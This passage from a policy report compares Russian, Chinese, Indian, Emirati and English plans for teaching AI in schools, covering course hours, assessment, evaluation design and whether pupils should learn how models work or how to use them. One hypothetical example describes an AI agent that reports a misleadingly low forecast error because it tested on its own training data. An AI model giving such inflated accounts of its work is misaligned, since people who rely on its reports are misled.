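The monitoring of Moscow IT classes in 2025/26 came without figures, but the trial of the AI and information security course gives the ministry an unusually good opportunity to measure results. More than a thousand schools are teaching the course in 2026/27 and most others are not, so the ministry could test pupils in both groups this year at modest cost.

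It would have to allow for differences that existed already, because some trial schools are selective. Suppose pupils take a 20-question test in January and again in May:

| | January | May | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial schools | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Other schools | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The course appears to raise scores by five points if only the May scores are compared, but by three if the gains are compared. Three points could still be too high if pupils in selective schools learn faster whatever they study, so the ministry should choose comparison schools that resemble the trial schools.

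The course is due to reach every school on 1 September 2027. After that, there will be no large group of untaught pupils of the same age for comparison, so it will be much harder to find out whether the effect lasts. The ministry could keep a comparison group by starting the course a year later in some randomly chosen schools, but it would have to explain the delay to parents.

### Four national plans compared

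The four other plans differ in almost every respect, including how firmly they bind schools.

| Country | Grades or ages | Hours of AI | Compulsory? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, new AI course | grades 5–11 | probably 34 a year | yes, according to the minister | September 2027 |
| China | all school stages | not stated | local authorities must assess AI literacy | framework issued November 2026 |
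| India, schools of the central board | grades 6–8, with groundwork in 3–5 | 20 a year in grades 6–8 | schools are "advised" to teach it | 2026/27 |
| UAE | all three school cycles | not stated | yes, in government schools | 2025/26 |
| England | ages 5–16 | not stated | partly | announced November 2026 |

If Russia keeps to its plan, pupils in grades 6–8 will have 102 hours of lessons on AI and information security (34 a year), compared with 60 hours of AI (20 a year) under the Indian curriculum. But the Russian figure is uncertain and includes lessons on online fraud, while the Indian figure leaves out many hours of related work.

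### Should AI be a separate subject?

The UAE has moved in the opposite direction from Russia. It made AI a compulsory subject in all government schools from 2025/26, according to *Computational Thinking & Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides from India's Central Board of Secondary Education. A year later, the Emirati education ministry merged that subject with Design, Innovation and Computer Science to form "Artificial Intelligence and Technology", which covers all three school cycles, according to *UAE approves school curriculum changes for 2026-27* (Rasheed, 2026). The ministry also changed the priority of topics after the merger.

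A week later, the prime minister announced an AI curriculum for all schools after a Cabinet decision, according to *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (Paul, 2026). This may extend the teaching to private schools, which the original rule didn't cover.

One advantage of a merger is less repetition. From September 2027, a Russian tenth-grader will probably be taught about the limits of chatbots in both computer science and the AI course, possibly by teachers who haven't discussed it with each other. Kravtsov seemed to prefer a merger in his statement of 6 August.

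The separate course has an advantage too, because its fixed weekly hour protects the AI topics. In a merged subject, a teacher who falls behind can drop them to finish the programming. A school can also give the separate hour to a teacher from another department if its only computer science teacher is overworked.

England will teach digital and media literacy in several subjects, including English, computing and citizenship, according to the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026). Primary pupils will learn to recognise misleading content, and secondary pupils will go on to study bias. The new content also covers how algorithms and AI-generated material shape the information people see. A new Computing GCSE, an exam course that pupils usually start at 14, will combine programming with practical skills in data and AI.

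English teachers are well placed to discuss whether a text is reliable, and they see their classes several times a week. But England's plan has the same weakness as Russia's new cross-subject outcome on using AI. No single teacher is responsible for the skill, although England's plan, unlike Russia's outcome, names the subjects that should teach it.

### What an Indian sixth-grader learns

The Indian curriculum is the easiest of the four to judge because the school board, CBSE, has published its hours, handbooks and examples. CBSE (2026) introduced the curriculum for grades 3–8 in a circular of 1 April. The board is an autonomous body under the national education ministry and covers only part of the country's schools.

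Grades 3–5 have 50 hours a year of "computational thinking" and no AI. Pupils learn to break problems into parts, spot patterns and follow step-by-step procedures, mostly through puzzles within existing maths lessons. Grades 6–8 have 100 hours a year: 40 of more advanced computational thinking, 20 of AI and 40 for two projects. Schools may adjust all these figures.

Sixth-graders learn about the same three kinds of machine learning that Russia's 2024 extracurricular course introduces in grade 7. The handbook explains them without equations or code. It compares labelled data to a pile of exercise books with names on them, and unlabelled data to a pile without names, which the teacher has to group by handwriting. The slides sum up the aim as "Recognise — not build", and pupils then say which kind of learning matches each of several examples, such as filtering junk email or a game program that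 improves after it wins or loses.

Not all the examples work. The slides compare unsupervised learning to sorting a cupboard into shirts, trousers and socks without being told which is which. But a child of eleven already knows what a sock is, so she is using known categories. A better example would be sorting a box of unfamiliar shells into groups of her own. The teacher could then ask whether another child would make the same groups.

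The projects are closer to real data work. Pupils collect weather data and compare regions in grade 6, plan a week's meals from nutrition data in grade 7, and analyse participation in sport in grade 8. They finish with a presentation, not a written exam.

Much of this needs no computer, and the board doesn't expect pupils to have one for assessments. Russian village schools with slow internet could easily copy that approach, particularly for grades 5 and 6. But pupils can't learn to check a chatbot's answers without seeing some. A teacher could print ten answers in advance, some of them wrong, and have the class use a textbook to find the mistakes.

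### Announcing first, preparing later

India launched the curriculum at the start of the school year, before training the teachers. News On AIR's *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum* (2026) reported in May that teachers would train during the summer break and lessons would begin when schools reopened. The board's plans include one-day workshops that count as six hours of training, about three times as long as the Moscow session for maths and physics teachers but still short for someone who has never taught the topic.

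The plan for older pupils went worse. On 23 October the National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), which develops India's national teaching materials, released an AI module for grades 9–12. The module takes 20 hours and includes exercises that don't need computers or internet access (Mehta, 2026, *NCERT Introduces 20-Hour AI Module For Classes 9 To 12*). Its five units cover AI in everyday life, how machines learn, why AI gets things wrong, privacy and responsible use, and modern AI tools (Hindustan Times, 2026, *NCERT releases AI module for Classes 9 to 12*).

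Six days later the central board dropped AI from grade 9 for the current school year, as Hindustan Times' *CBSE revises Class 9 curriculum, drops CT and AI modules* (2026) reported. This was its sixth revision of the grade 9 scheme in seven months, according to Hindustan Times' *CBSE revises Class 9 scheme 6th time in 7 months* (2026).

China's education ministry also had to fill in details after its announcement. In April it launched an "AI Plus Education" plan that included dedicated AI courses in primary and secondary schools, but it did not issue a framework for what pupils should achieve until 30 November. An official said the framework was urgently needed because the goals for AI literacy were unclear and teachers lacked guidance, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026). Because the newspaper is state-run, its report of these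 problems is more credible than the praise in the same article.

Russia also announced its AI course before the details were ready, but the later delay probably helped, because Russia now has a trial year before the general launch. The Indian board's timetable included no trial year for grades 3–8.

### Who checks what pupils have learned?

China has gone furthest on assessment. Its AI literacy framework has 12 indicators in four areas: values, knowledge, skills and thinking. Primary pupils should get hands-on experience, junior secondary pupils should work with AI on practical tasks, and senior pupils should use it to tackle complex ones. Local authorities must include AI literacy in their evaluations of schools and pupils, according to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026). The same official report includes a warning against turning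 the indicators into another exam, which would add to pupils' workload.

These two instructions are hard to follow together. Schools pay attention to what inspectors measure, so measuring AI literacy should get it taught, but it also gives schools a reason to rehearse the answers with pupils. Answers about "values" are particularly easy to rehearse, since a pupil can write that AI must serve humanity without having thought about it. The ministry wants authorities to assess pupils through practical work, which is harder to fake but takes far longer to mark.

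Russia's AI course will probably have no marks, so pupils won't cram for it, but nobody will know what they learned. Anonymous tests in a sample of schools would show what pupils learned without giving them a reason to cram, because the results wouldn't affect any pupil or teacher.

Reports from Chinese classrooms also show how easily teaching with AI gets confused with teaching about it. Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) describes a Beijing school where an AI system analyses homework and writes exercises, and another where one checks pupils' code. In both cases, teachers are using AI. The article's main example of teaching about AI comes from Wenzhou, in eastern China, where pupils made digital avatars that present the city's culture in the local dialect. This teaches them to use a generator, but a teacher would have to add something to make them think about how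 the avatar works, for instance by asking whether they would recognise a fake one of their head teacher.

### How models work, or how to use them?

Gu and Ericson's *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025) reviewed research published since 2020 and found little agreement on what "AI literacy" means or how to teach it. Some studies treat AI as technical detail to understand, some as a tool to use, and others as something that affects society. A course that succeeds by one of these standards can therefore fail by the other two.

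The argument has become sharper because AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. It is no longer obvious why a seventeen-year-old should spend weeks writing a training loop that a chatbot can produce in seconds.

The case for teaching how models work is that this knowledge lasts. The calculation for adjusting a weight is the same as it was decades ago, and models still need to be tested on new data. Advice on wording prompts changes with each generation of chatbots. The Indian state of Punjab, which made AI a core subject in grades 1–12 of its government schools in July, plans to update the syllabus every six months, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). Russia took 14 years to replace the standard for its senior classes, so it should concentrate on teaching ideas that change slowly.

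This knowledge also helps people check what AI produces. Suppose Ilya, the hypothetical pupil on the advanced course, asks an AI agent to build a forecast for the school canteen. The agent writes the program and reports an average error of four lunches a day. Ilya asks which days it used for the test and learns that they were the same 60 days it used to fit the model. On 12 new days, the average error is 19 lunches. Ilya could find the problem without writing any code, but he needed to know that a fair test uses days the model wasn't fitted to. A pupil who had only learned to write good prompts would probably have accepted the error of four lunches.

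The case for teaching pupils to use AI and judge its answers is that it helps all of them now. Almost all of today's pupils will use AI, but very few will train a model. If a chatbot gives Dasha, who takes the basic course, the wrong year for a battle, she needs a second source or enough history to suspect a mistake. Knowing about weights and gradients won't help her notice it. Existing evidence suggests that pupils are weak in these skills. *A systematic literature review of generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) literacy in schools* found that they were moderately well informed about generative AI but struggled to write prompts and evaluate the answers critically.

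Technical lessons also take up much of the available time when a class has only one hour a week. Students could spend a month on how a neural network learns and only vaguely remember a diagram of circles joined by lines. They could instead use that month to check forty chatbot answers.

But lessons on "using AI" can easily end up teaching teenagers what they already do at home. Judging an AI's answer depends mostly on knowing the subject, so a history or physics teacher may be better placed to teach this skill than the AI teacher.

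Both sides are right about different pupils. Those with one hour a week should mostly practise checking AI answers, with a few lessons on how models learn from examples and why they can give wrong answers that sound certain. The Indian handbook suggests that eleven-year-olds can follow the basic idea without any mathematics. Pupils with four hours a week need the technical part, because they will be checking programs and models, which requires knowing how they work.

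### What the Russian plan favours

Russia's plan mostly follows this division. The AI and information security course and the basic computer science outcome for grades 10 and 11 emphasise use and judgement, while the advanced outcomes emphasise technical knowledge.

The state computer science textbook is harder to classify, because Kravtsov's list of topics for it combines the mathematics of AI with writing prompts. The list is sensible for the advanced course, but if the same chapters are also meant for pupils with one lesson a week, they cover much more than the basic outcome requires, and teachers will have to decide which pages to leave out.
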